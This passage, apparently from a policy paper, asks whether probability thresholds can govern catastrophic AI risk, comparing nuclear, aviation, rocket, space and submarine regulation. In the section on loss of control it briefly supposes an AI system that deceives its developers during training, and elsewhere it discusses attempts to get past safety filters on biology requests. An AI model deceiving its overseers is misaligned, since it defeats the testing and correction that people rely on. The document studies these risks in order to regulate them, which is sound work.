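A recent proposal tries to give regulators what the argument against thresholds claims they lack: a numerical limit for an AI system and a test that the system passes or fails. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, illustrate it with a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to recognise pedestrians in camera images. The procedure has six steps:

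1. The regulator sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of disturbances that the system must cope with, such as glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise.
2. The tester takes a random sample of images that the system classifies correctly, and makes many randomly disturbed copies of each, staying within ε.
3. For every copy, the tester records how much confidence the system places in its strongest wrong answer.
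4. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, the tester applies a mathematical transformation and checks again.
5. From the fitted normal curve, the tester calculates the probability that a random disturbance makes the system misclassify that image.
6. The tester averages the results over all the images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to lie from the true one. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

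The tester doesn't need access to the system's internals. Levy and Perl report that on small networks, where an exact calculation is feasible, the sampling method came within 1% of the exact answer. It took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

This looks like a good way to measure error rates of a few per cent. But in the braking example δ is one in a billion per hour. For a margin of *t* at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

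*n* = ln(100) / (2*t*<sup>2</sup>)

images. If *t* is one in a billion, *n* is about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and a tester who got through a million images a second would need more than 70,000 years. Levy and Perl do acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, and they present the example as a proof of concept, without data from a real brake.

Assuming a normal curve is a further weakness. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the mean, and a few thousand samples can't show that the curve is still accurate that far out. Butler and Finelli warned against the same kind of extrapolation, from failure rates that testers can observe to rates too low to observe.

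Better statistics might fix both problems, but the method still wouldn't bound the probability of a catastrophe. It estimates how often random disturbances within a fixed range lead to a wrong answer. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, whereas a terrorist would search for the inputs that get past a model's safeguards. They also exclude inputs outside the agreed range, and warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic flaw. With language models, tests that use random typing errors often fail the check for a normal distribution, in which case the tester can't issue a certificate for that range of inputs.

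Failure is also harder to identify in a language model than in a brake. A brake either detects the pedestrian or doesn't, so the tester knows which results are wrong. With a language model, the catastrophe would usually depend on a long series of outputs and on what people did with them. A certificate might still help with one component of a larger system, for example by bounding how often a filter for dangerous biology questions lets one through because the user has swapped a word for a synonym. Levy and Perl don't claim much more than this, and they list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

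### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A developer that can't test its way to 1 in 100 million might try to get there by calculation. Four safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred give a combined failure probability of 1 in 100 million, provided that they fail independently. But the calculation could itself be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

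P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety analysis supplies only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is right. Suppose this is 1 in 100 million, the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is flawed. The total is

0.00000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. That is a thousand times the figure in the analysis, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the developer added safeguards until the calculated risk fell to one in a trillion, the total would barely change.

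A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is also optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny given to those in top journals, and a paper can contain a serious error without being retracted. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic, and hospitals get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong even though they have every reason to be careful.

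"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an analysis can fail into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model and a mistake in the calculation. For AI, the theory is the obvious weak point. If an analysis of an AI system had a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe given a flaw were 1%, the total risk would be at least 1 in 1,000, however small the calculated risk was.

Particle physicists have faced the same objection. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a paper on how courts should treat experiments that might cause a disaster, describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. It is hard to imagine an argument reliable enough to support a probability that small.

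Ord and colleagues agree that a flawed analysis can generally overstate a risk just as easily as understate it, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any error must understate it. An estimate of 10% is far more robust. Even if there were a 50% chance that the analysis behind it was worthless and the real risk was zero, the overall probability would still be 5%. So a mediocre analysis could give a regulator good grounds for thinking that a developer had exceeded a strict limit, but it could never show that a developer had complied.

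A developer could reduce the chance of error by commissioning a second analysis. If two analyses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk is still 1% when both are wrong, the total risk falls to about 2 in 100 million. Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for this reason. But two teams of AI researchers would probably rely on the same theories and many of the same tests, so they could easily make the same mistake, as the programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

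Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more sceptical conclusion. They argue that no model can supply the probability that the model itself is wrong, or the risk if it is, so someone has to guess both. They are right about this. A very low risk estimate for a poorly understood system therefore rests mainly on judgment, however much calculation went into it.

### Cyberattack, biological attack and loss of control

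The evidence is better for some AI catastrophes than for others. Criminals attack computer systems constantly, so analysts have at least some data on how often attacks occur. They can also test how well an AI model performs individual steps of an attack, such as writing a phishing email, and can check many of their predictions within months.

Even here, simple statistics can mislead because attackers learn from their failures, as Touzet and colleagues point out. If a company blocks 100 phishing attempts, the 3/*n* formula gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance that the next one succeeds. But the attacker has seen 100 attempts fail and learned from them, so the real chance may be higher. Extrapolating from ordinary attacks to one that shuts down a country's power grid is also risky, because no physical law connects the frequency of small attacks with that of large ones, as one does for asteroids.

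Mass-casualty biological attacks are so rare that their past frequency is of little use for estimating their probability. Researchers can measure whether an AI model makes people better at particular tasks. Suppose they found that it raised a group's chance of producing a pathogen from 5% to 10%. The model would add 5 percentage points to the annual probability that a group produces one if one group tried every year, but only 0.05 points if one group tried every century. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases, and Touzet and colleagues note that data on the risk without AI are also lacking.

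Loss of control is the hardest of the three to estimate because there are no past catastrophes to count, and the published scenarios that Touzet and colleagues mention deal mainly with cyber and biological risks. Touzet and colleagues do sketch how an analysis might begin. The analyst draws a diagram with the loss of control at the centre, its possible causes on one side and its consequences on the other. One possible cause is an AI system that deceives its developers during training. The analyst then adds barriers on both sides, such as adversarial testing before the loss of control and an internationally coordinated shutdown after it.

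The diagram shows which probabilities the analyst needs, but not where to get them. To estimate how often testing would catch a deceptive system, for example, researchers would need to know how many such systems had passed their tests. So the estimate depends on judgment at almost every step. Superforecasters and specialists have so far agreed more closely about AI's contribution to cyber and biological risks than about existential catastrophe.

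Touzet and colleagues still think these risks are worth quantifying, though they warn against trusting a figure because it looks precise. Analysts can use the numbers to rank scenarios, find the step at which AI adds the most danger and decide what to study next, even if the total is wrong by a factor of ten.

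## Probability thresholds in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight

In most industries where governments limit the probability of a rare disaster, the limit only guides the regulator. Companies must follow rules about things an inspector can check, such as the quality of a weld or the steps of a test. The clearest exception is rocket launches, where the probability limit itself binds companies.

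### American safety goals for reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor licensed reactors for about two decades before anyone had a method for calculating how likely an accident was. A 1975 government study provided the method, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Until then, regulators made pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection in case one failed. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety asked it to consider numerical goals. The committee conceded that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought numbers would provide a yardstick for that judgment.

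The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. Under these goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to either nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death or their existing risk of dying from cancer. In figures that commenters and the NRC (2026) discussed during a recent rulemaking, these limits come to annual probabilities of 5 in 10 million for an early death, based on a background risk of about 1 in 2,000, and 2 in a million for a fatal cancer, based on a background risk of about 1 in 500.

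Nobody can check these goals by counting deaths. If 10,000 people live near a plant, about 20 of them die of cancer every year anyway, and that number varies by four or five from year to year through chance alone. A plant exactly at the limit would add one death every 50 years.

The NRC therefore uses two substitutes that are closer to the reactor. One is the frequency of core damage, with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The other is the frequency of a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate, with a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

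Engineers estimate both by breaking an accident into steps. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years, its backup generators all fail to start one time in 1,000, and the operators then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005

or 1 in 200,000 per year. A full assessment adds up a great many such sequences. Plants have lost grid power and tested generators often enough to supply good data for the first two numbers in this one. Other inputs are much weaker, and for large earthquakes the NRC relies partly on panels of experts.

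The NRC took a long time to settle on the second substitute. The 1986 policy proposed a limit of one in a million per reactor-year for any "large release", without defining "large". In 1993 the staff concluded that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and the NRC let them stop trying to define the term. Anyone who drafts a limit on "AI catastrophe" could have the same problem, because the choice of definition can make the limit 1,000 times stricter or looser.

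### Why the goals are not licensing requirements

According to NRC records, the commissioners noted in 1990 that a sample of plants appeared to be safer than the health goals required, but decided that the estimates were too uncertain for numerical objectives to serve as "licensing standards or requirements". They also told the staff not to impose the benchmark for core damage frequency as a requirement. This contradicts Behrens and Özcan's claim that American operators have to demonstrate a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000.

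The NRC uses its safety goals to judge its regulations. An individual plant has to provide "adequate protection" of the public, a legal standard that the NRC has never turned into a number. It presumes that any plant complying with its regulations meets the standard.

The benchmarks still have practical consequences. Under guidance from 1997, if a plant's estimated core damage frequency is above 1 in 10,000 per year, the NRC expects any change the operator proposes to reduce that frequency or leave it unchanged. The benchmark also constrains the NRC, which has to show that a new requirement going beyond adequate protection would bring a substantial increase in safety that justifies the cost. A reduction of at least 1 in 10,000 in core damage frequency clearly counts as substantial, but the NRC needs a stronger argument for a smaller one.

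Where an estimate is weak, the NRC relies on safety margins and layers of protection instead. In some cases it has gone without a goal. In 2000 its staff considered a goal for land contamination, which Chernobyl had shown to be a major consequence of reactor accidents. They recommended against it, partly because their tools for estimating contamination were poor. A government that sets probability limits for AI might similarly limit the harms that are easiest to estimate, which may not be the worst.

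Experience can eventually show that the core damage estimates are wrong. If each of the roughly 95 US reactors were exactly at the benchmark, one would suffer core damage about once a century. Among the world's roughly 440 reactors, it would happen about every 23 years. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all happened within 32 years, so the benchmark is at least not wildly wrong for reactors as a whole. This feedback is slow, but the world survived all three accidents and engineers learned from them.

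### The dispute over the new reactor rule

The NRC recently had a chance to make the health goals binding when its staff put them into a draft of Part 53, a new set of licensing rules meant mainly for advanced reactors. In explaining the draft, the staff cited an earlier decision by the commissioners that the existing goals and metrics were sufficient for new plants.

The critics' argument closely resembled the one against an AI threshold. Stein (2022) objected in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* that the extra risk tends to be "buried under the noise" of variation in the background risk. Stein worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that supports nuclear power. The institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* concluded that nobody could comply with the draft requirement, because the health effects were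 too small to measure as it demanded.

They were right that the effects cannot be observed, as the example of the 10,000 neighbours shows, but engineers can still calculate the risk, as they do for the aviation limit. The NRC was cautious for a different reason. An edited draft in its records deletes the numerical limit as an inappropriate use of the health goals and cites the 1990 decision. In March 2024 the NRC's commissioners formally rejected writing the goals into Part 53.

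The NRC unveiled the final rule on 25 March 2026 (Marshall and Camacho, 2026, *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*). The rule contains no probability limit. An applicant has to analyse the risk using "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet objectives that the NRC finds acceptable (eCFR, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*). The applicant can propose both the metrics and the objectives, and the health goals remain one acceptable choice.

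The binding number in Part 53 is a radiation dose. For certain standard accidents, the applicant has to design the plant around a reference dose of 25 rem to someone outside it. The calculation assumes that the accident happens, so its probability doesn't affect the result.

Some commenters on the draft wanted a fixed limit on risk. One asked for an "actual number set" for calculations, and another warned that similar applicants could face different standards. The NRC replied that the rule has to suit very different designs. A molten salt reactor, for example, may not have a core that can be "damaged" in the usual sense. The NRC added that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough. Not everyone in the industry wanted to drop risk metrics. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) argued that a comprehensive metric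 could help complete the framework for advanced reactors.

Two of the exchanges bear on premise 2, the demand for an accepted method with a small enough error. One commenter objected to the term "risk performance" because people calculate risk but measure performance. The NRC answered that an outcome can be either measurable or calculable. Two other commenters said that an accurate estimate matters less than showing that the risk is well below the limit. The NRC agreed, and said that the size of the margin can help determine how rigorous the analysis has to be. So a rough method is enough if the plant's risk is far below the limit and the regulator trusts the method's upper bound. Reactor engineers can often supply such a bound, but experts disagree about what it is for an AI system.

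The NRC is still deciding which risk metrics it will accept. In August 2026, forty years after it adopted the safety goals, it asked for comments on a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

### Britain's two limits

British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million, according to Koessler and colleagues. The NRC's advisory committee proposed two similar levels in 1980, but the NRC didn't adopt them.

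The numbers are guidance for inspectors. British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Between the two levels, an operator has to show in a safety case that any further reduction would cost far too much for the safety it would add. The regulator judges each plant individually. Behrens and Özcan conclude that numerical thresholds play a smaller part in Britain than in the US or France.

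Setting two limits makes moderate errors in the estimate matter less. If the estimate is 1 in 100,000 and the true probability is three times higher or lower, the plant stays in the middle band and the operator's duty doesn't change. But the band spans only a factor of 100, and in the earlier example of an AI limit, competent teams disagreed by a factor of a million. Their estimates would put the same developer in all three zones.

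### One in a billion per flight-hour

US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulations require any failure that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance on that rule, Advisory Circular 25.1309, gives the figure of one in a billion per flight-hour. Manufacturers can in principle propose another way to comply, but the whole industry designs to that figure.

The limit applies to each type of failure, rather than to the aircraft as a whole. Its authors started from the historical record, in which airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours. About a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives 1 in 10 million. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure and divided the total among them:

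(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000.

This makes the limit easier to check, because the total accident rate is observable even though nobody can observe a one-in-a-billion failure rate for a particular valve. Airlines worldwide fly roughly 80 million hours a year. If every airliner were exactly at the combined limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour, system failures would cause about eight catastrophic accidents a year, and investigators would soon know if the true number were much higher.

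To show compliance, the manufacturer lists the ways each system can fail, classifies them by severity and uses data on components to calculate the probability of the worst ones. The FAA can refuse to certify the aircraft. Regardless of the calculated probability, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. This rule protects passengers from some errors in the calculation.

DO-178C, the standard the FAA accepts for aircraft software, does not require a failure probability, because its predecessor, DO-178B, had concluded that no available method could estimate one reliably enough. The manufacturer instead assigns each program a level from A to E, depending on how bad a failure could be. Level A, for software that could cause a catastrophe, has 71 objectives for planning, reviewing and testing the code, while Level D has 26. One Level A objective is to show by testing that every condition in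 a decision can change that decision's outcome on its own.

An inspector can check whether a company has met all 71 objectives, but meeting them doesn't establish any particular failure rate. When manufacturers calculate that a system meets the one-in-a-billion limit, they generally leave out errors in software, the part of an airliner that most resembles AI, and rely on the development process to prevent those errors. An AI model is harder to check by these methods than ordinary software, because nobody wrote its decisions as lines of code that a tester could go through.

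The Boeing 737 MAX shows that the safety calculation depends on how people classify failures. Boeing had judged that an erroneous activation of its new flight-control software would be less than catastrophic, because pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. The strictest requirements therefore didn't apply, and the software could act on data from a single faulty sensor. Two aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. If the fleet had flown a million hours by then, a failure at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening even once. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, which prevented further crashes, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing fixed it.

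### Rocket launches

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, and it sets the risk limits in the regulations themselves. Under rules adopted in 2020, the expected number of casualties among the public, counting serious injuries as well as deaths, must not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch. No individual may face a risk above one in a million. The FAA can refuse the licence if the operator's analysis doesn't meet these limits.

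In 2016, the FAA replaced separate expected-casualty limits of 30 in a million for different hazards with a single limit of 1 in 10,000. It gave the new limit only one significant figure because it considered the calculations too uncertain to justify more precision.

New rockets fail often, and a rocket that has never flown has no record from which to calculate a failure rate. The FAA therefore specifies which flights an estimate must take into account. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the operator must consider all previous flights by vehicles that other companies developed and launched in similar circumstances. After two flights, the estimate must reflect the vehicle's own record. Even an experienced company can't simply declare that a new rocket's first launch has a 99% chance of success, though people can still argue about which circumstances are similar.

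The estimate can be poor without making the limit unenforceable, because the expected number of casualties is, roughly,

*E* = *P* × *C*

where *P* is the probability that the rocket fails and *C* is the average number of casualties if it does. A rocket with a 50% chance of failure meets the limit if *C* is at most 0.0002. If *C* is at most 0.0001, the rocket meets the limit even if it is certain to fail. The operator can reduce *C* by launching over the ocean, closing the area below to ships and aircraft, and fitting a system that destroys the rocket if it veers off course. To calculate *C*, analysts need to know where the debris would fall and how many people are there, and they have physics and population maps for that.

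This shows that regulators can enforce a limit on rare disasters by making the most uncertain factor almost irrelevant. The method can still fail, because *C* depends on the safety equipment working. When SpaceX's first Starship went out of control in April 2023, its destruct system took much longer than expected to break up the rocket, and the FAA required corrective action before the next launch.

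An AI developer could try something similar by running a dangerous model only on computers with no access to the outside world. That might work for an experiment, but it is much harder for a product that hundreds of millions of people use, because the company makes its money by connecting the model to the world. For human extinction, *C* is eight billion, so the developer can reduce the risk only by lowering *P*.

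The FAA's method for new rockets is also little help in estimating *P*. If 50 previous AI models have caused no catastrophe, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 6% on the probability that the next one will. A rocket company can use a bound that high, but it is too high to show that an AI developer has met Russell's limit.

### Contaminating icy moons

Jupiter's moon Europa probably has an ocean under its ice. If a spacecraft carried microbes from Earth into that ocean, the microbes might multiply, and scientists could never be sure whether any life they found there was native. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that a mission contaminates such an ocean. COSPAR's policy isn't law, although the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges states to avoid harmful contamination. NASA has applied the limit through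 its internal rules, so the agency that flies the mission also enforces it.

This resembles the AI problem more closely than reactors or aircraft do. No one has observed the event, it could be irreversible, and several factors that determine its probability are unknown.

Mission planners traditionally estimated the probability of contaminating a moon's ocean by multiplying five numbers: the number of microbes on the spacecraft at launch, the fraction that would survive the journey, the chance that the spacecraft hits the moon, the chance that a surviving microbe reaches liquid water, and the chance that it grows there. Engineers can count microbes and calculate trajectories, but nobody knows how likely an organism from Earth is to grow in an ocean that nobody has sampled. If each of the five numbers were ten times too low, the result would be 100,000 times too low, and a calculated probability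 of 1 in 10 million would really be 1 in 100.

In 2012 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that planners stop doing this unless they had solid data on the value, variation and independence of every factor. It proposed yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the place has liquid water and whether it has the chemical elements and energy that life needs. A single confident "no" is enough for the mission to go ahead with ordinary precautions. If every answer leaves contamination possible, the planners have to sterilise the spacecraft thoroughly or cancel the mission.

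The council kept a number for the part of the problem that depends largely on orbits and engineering. One of its questions was whether the spacecraft had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a habitable environment within 1,000 years. It removed numbers from the part that depends on unknown biology. A regulator could divide an AI risk in the same way, for example by asking for the probability that thieves steal a model but not for the probability that a superintelligent system would want to escape.

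But COSPAR kept its limit, and the team behind Europa Clipper, which NASA launched in 2024, still calculated a probability of contamination. A numerical limit can evidently remain in official policy long after a respected panel has advised against the method behind it. No mission will show whether the panel was right as long as no one can detect contamination.

### Submarines without probabilities

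The US Navy went further and excluded probabilities from the evidence it accepts. In April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. Before the dive, the shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 such joints with ultrasound and found about 14% of them below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the joints may have been substandard. The Navy had the data to make this estimate, but nobody was required to act on it before the submarine went to sea.

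Later that year, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification programme for the parts of a submarine that keep water out and the parts that let the crew recover from flooding. To certify a submarine, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", which means facts that someone else can verify from observations, measurements or tests. The Navy accepts a record showing that a named inspector tested a particular weld, but not a calculation that the hull has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, because nobody can verify that figure. If the evidence for a component is missing, the Navy treats the component as uncertified, even if it is probably sound.

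Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat. Since SUBSAFE began, it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which the programme had not certified. Better designs and training presumably explain some of the improvement, but the drop is too large to dismiss as evidence that SUBSAFE worked. The Navy made submarines much safer without knowing the probability that one would sink.

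Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system either meets or doesn't. SUBSAFE can base certification on deterministic requirements because engineers know what keeps a submarine afloat. They can calculate the pressure at a given depth and test whether a weld can withstand it. Nobody has an equivalent list of properties that would make an advanced AI system safe, so a regulator wouldn't know what objective evidence to demand.

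### Which of these conditions AI meets

The older probability thresholds worked best where engineers had component data and understood the physics, trials were frequent, and a regulator could refuse approval.

| | Component data | Known physics | Repeated trials | Approval can be withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactors | Yes | Mostly | Yes, over thousands of reactor-years | Yes |
| Airliner hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes, over millions of flights | Yes |
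| Airliner software | No | No | Yes, mostly after certification | Yes |
| Rockets | Some | Yes | Few for a new vehicle | Yes |
| Missions to icy moons | For the spacecraft | For the flight, not the biology | No | Yes, by the space agency |
| Submarine hulls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced AI | For some safeguards | No | For minor failures | Only if a law allows it |

AI companies can collect component data only on the systems around a model, such as how often a filter blocks requests about biological weapons or how often servers fail. The model itself doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. Touzet and colleagues describe models as "grown" from data and computing power, and point out that developers have no complete blueprint of how a model works. Developers can't infer the chance that a model deceives people from its billions of parameters, the way an aircraft engineer can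 infer the failure rate of a hydraulic system from that of a pump.

Without a blueprint, regulators also can't use most deterministic requirements like those in aviation. To enforce a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, a regulator must be able to list the possible failures. Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI systems whose safety can be verified mathematically, so that governments could demand firm guarantees against the worst outcomes. Today's most capable models aren't built that way, but if the research succeeded, it would provide some of the assurance that physics provides for a submarine hull.

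AI systems go through far more trials than any aircraft, because people use them billions of times, but these trials mostly reveal common failures, such as wrong answers or leaked data. The record from past use also goes out of date quickly. An airliner can fly for 30 years with the same basic design, whereas an AI company may replace its best model within months, and the new model's added capabilities also make it more dangerous.

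In most of these industries, the company seeking approval also estimates the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds can give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. In aviation, crashes would eventually expose an estimate that was too low, but an AI company could understate the probability of losing control by a factor of 1,000 for years without being found out.

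Governments can create the last of the four conditions themselves. A parliament can require a licence for advanced AI systems even if nobody can estimate their risk, just as the US licensed reactors before 1975. The government could then copy the NRC and use a probability threshold to judge its own rules rather than individual companies. Developers would not be penalised for exceeding the threshold, so they could not escape a penalty by disputing the estimate. But the NRC could compare its goals with risk assessments of real plants and see that the plants did better than the goals required. An AI regulator that tried this would get estimates on both sides of any moderate threshold, and would not know whether its rules were too weak or already stricter than necessary.

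## Conservative proxies: limiting something observable instead

Governments want people to drive safely, but a speed limit is much easier to enforce than a law requiring safe driving. The limit is an imperfect proxy, since some people drive safely above it and others dangerously below it. LawAI, a research institute, uses this example in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* to explain why lawmakers accept imperfect proxies.

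An AI regulator could similarly limit something observable, such as what a model can do in a test, and set the limit so strictly that the probability of catastrophe almost certainly stays below the threshold. It would then never have to estimate the probability for a particular developer. The proxy can be crude as long as it errs towards overstating the risk.

### From a probability to a capability

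Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive an observable limit from a probability threshold:

1. Set the threshold, including the harm and the period it covers.
2. Model the paths to harm, for example from a model that can explain how to acquire a biological weapon to the deaths and economic damage that an attack would cause.
3. Use those risk models to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold if nobody took further precautions.
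4. Work out which safety measures would bring the risk back below the threshold, and require them for every AI system that reaches that level.

Ideally, the second step would cover every path to harm. That is extremely difficult for a technology with so many uses, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios. But any scenario the analysts leave out counts as zero risk, which makes the total too low. A regulator that wants a conservative proxy has to add a margin for the scenarios nobody thought of.

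The third step needs information that no single organisation has. Companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about who is trying to build weapons and how competent they are. Both can learn from near misses and small-scale harms.

Companies that set capability thresholds have mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that is. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the ability have no access to the model. It can also make thresholds inconsistent, because a company might unknowingly accept a 1 in 1,000 risk from cyberattacks and a 1 in 1 million risk from biological attacks of the same severity. Deriving both thresholds from one probability would avoid this inconsistency.

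But because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want the calculation to inform the capability threshold without determining it. They think companies should also consider expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as several independent layers of protection. A company might calculate that its capability threshold allows too much risk and still keep the threshold, because it has good reasons to distrust the estimate or because the capability brings large benefits.

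This is sensible advice for a company, but it weakens the case for conservative proxies. If a company can keep a capability threshold that is looser than the calculation requires, a regulator can enforce that threshold but can't claim that it keeps the probability below the limit. To make that claim, the regulator would have to ensure that other considerations only make the threshold stricter than the calculation requires, never looser.

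### One in 100,000 per attempt

Suppose a government decides that an AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 per year to the probability of a mass-casualty biological attack. Its intelligence agencies believe that at most 10 groups attempt such an attack each year. If the model adds *d* to each attempt's chance of success, it adds at most 10 × *d* to the annual probability, so

*d* ≤ 0.0001 / 10 = 0.00001

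or 1 in 100,000 per attempt.

The obvious way to measure *d* is a trial in which volunteers attempt harmless versions of the necessary laboratory work. Suppose half of 300 volunteers have the model's help, and 10% of the others succeed without it. The trial can reliably detect only an increase of about 10 percentage points or more, which is 10,000 times the limit. Detecting an increase at the limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 28 billion volunteers.

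A harder task gives a better bound. If 300 people use the model and none of them completes the whole task, the 3/*n* rule gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on their chance of success. That is still 1,000 times too high, but the regulator can also count the company's safeguards. Suppose the company has a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and testers make 3,000 realistic attempts to get past it without succeeding once. The upper bound on the filter's failure rate is then 0.1%. An attacker who wants the model's help has to get past the filter and then carry out the work, so the bound on *d* is

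0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

which is exactly the limit.

This is about the best a conservative proxy can do. The government could require no successes among 300 volunteers and no leaks in 3,000 attempts on the filter. A company could afford both tests, an inspector could check the results, and nobody would have to estimate the probability of an attack for that company.

But the calculation is less conservative than it looks. Groups able to get past the filter are probably also better than average at biology, so multiplying the two bounds understates the risk. Attackers can also try more than once. A group that makes 100 separate attempts on a filter that fails one time in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of getting through. If all ten groups did that, the bound on the added risk would rise to about 1 in 100 per year, a hundred times the limit.

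The volunteers may also be a poor guide to real attackers. Someone who spends a few weekends on a study has much less time and motivation than a group that spends two years on an attack. Koessler and colleagues think a twelve-month period for the rule might suit companies' planning, but they point out that a biological weapon can take several years to develop. If the rule covered only attacks within a year of a model's release, it would miss a group that started with the model's help and finished later.

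### Default assumptions in US cancer regulation

Toxicologists face a similar problem, because the effects they care about can be too small to detect. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may want to know what dose of a chemical would cause cancer in one person in 100,000. Researchers can't detect an effect that small in an experiment on a few hundred rats, but they can find the dose at which about 10% of the animals develop tumours.

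When nobody knows how a chemical causes cancer, EPA scientists generally assume that at low doses the risk is proportional to the dose. They start from a lower bound on the dose that causes tumours in 10% of cases. To find the dose that carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, they divide that lower bound by 10,000, because 1 in 100,000 is one ten-thousandth of 10%. If the lower bound were 20 milligrams a day, the result would be 0.002 milligrams a day.

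Nobody has observed the risk at 0.002 milligrams. But the body can often repair a small amount of damage, and the true risk is then lower than the straight-line estimate. Assuming a straight line is therefore conservative for many chemicals.

These defaults influence a great deal of regulation, but they are not binding. EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), which are described in their own text as "guidance only", tell scientists to start with the available evidence and use a default only where that evidence is missing or poor. A company that thinks a default exaggerates the danger of its chemical therefore has a reason to pay for research. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the EPA needed principles for choosing defaults and for deciding when to depart from them. Without such principles, a company could try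 to negotiate every default.

An AI regulator could adopt defaults too. It might assume, for example, that thieves will steal any model that a company hasn't secured to a given standard, unless the company has good evidence that they won't.

But the EPA's straight line would be a dangerous default for AI. Toxicologists extrapolate downwards, from high doses they have tested to low doses they haven't. If risk rises faster than the dose, a straight line from zero to the tested dose overstates the risk at the doses in between. AI regulators often have to extrapolate upwards, from models they have tested to more capable ones. A model that helps with four of the five steps in an attack might add almost no risk, while one that helps with all five might add a great deal. A straight line through the weaker models would then understate the risk from the stronger one.

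### A cap on the reliability that operators may claim

Some reactors have a computer that shuts them down when something goes wrong. An operator might calculate that this computer fails once in every 100 million times it is needed, but British inspectors would be unlikely to accept the figure. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the lowest failure rate an operator can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system is once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

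Inspectors should assume that a computer-based system fails about three times in ten unless the operator makes a strong case for a lower rate. To make that case, the operator has to show that the developers worked to a very high standard, and an independent team has to examine the finished system thoroughly.

Another cap applies to events that disable several backups at once, such as a shared design error. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), an operator should generally claim a failure probability no lower than 1 in 100,000 for a simple system, and perhaps no lower than 1 in 1,000 for a complex or novel one. ONR calls the 1 in 100,000 figure a judgement about what the available data and methods can support. An operator who needs greater reliability must provide at least two independent safety measures.

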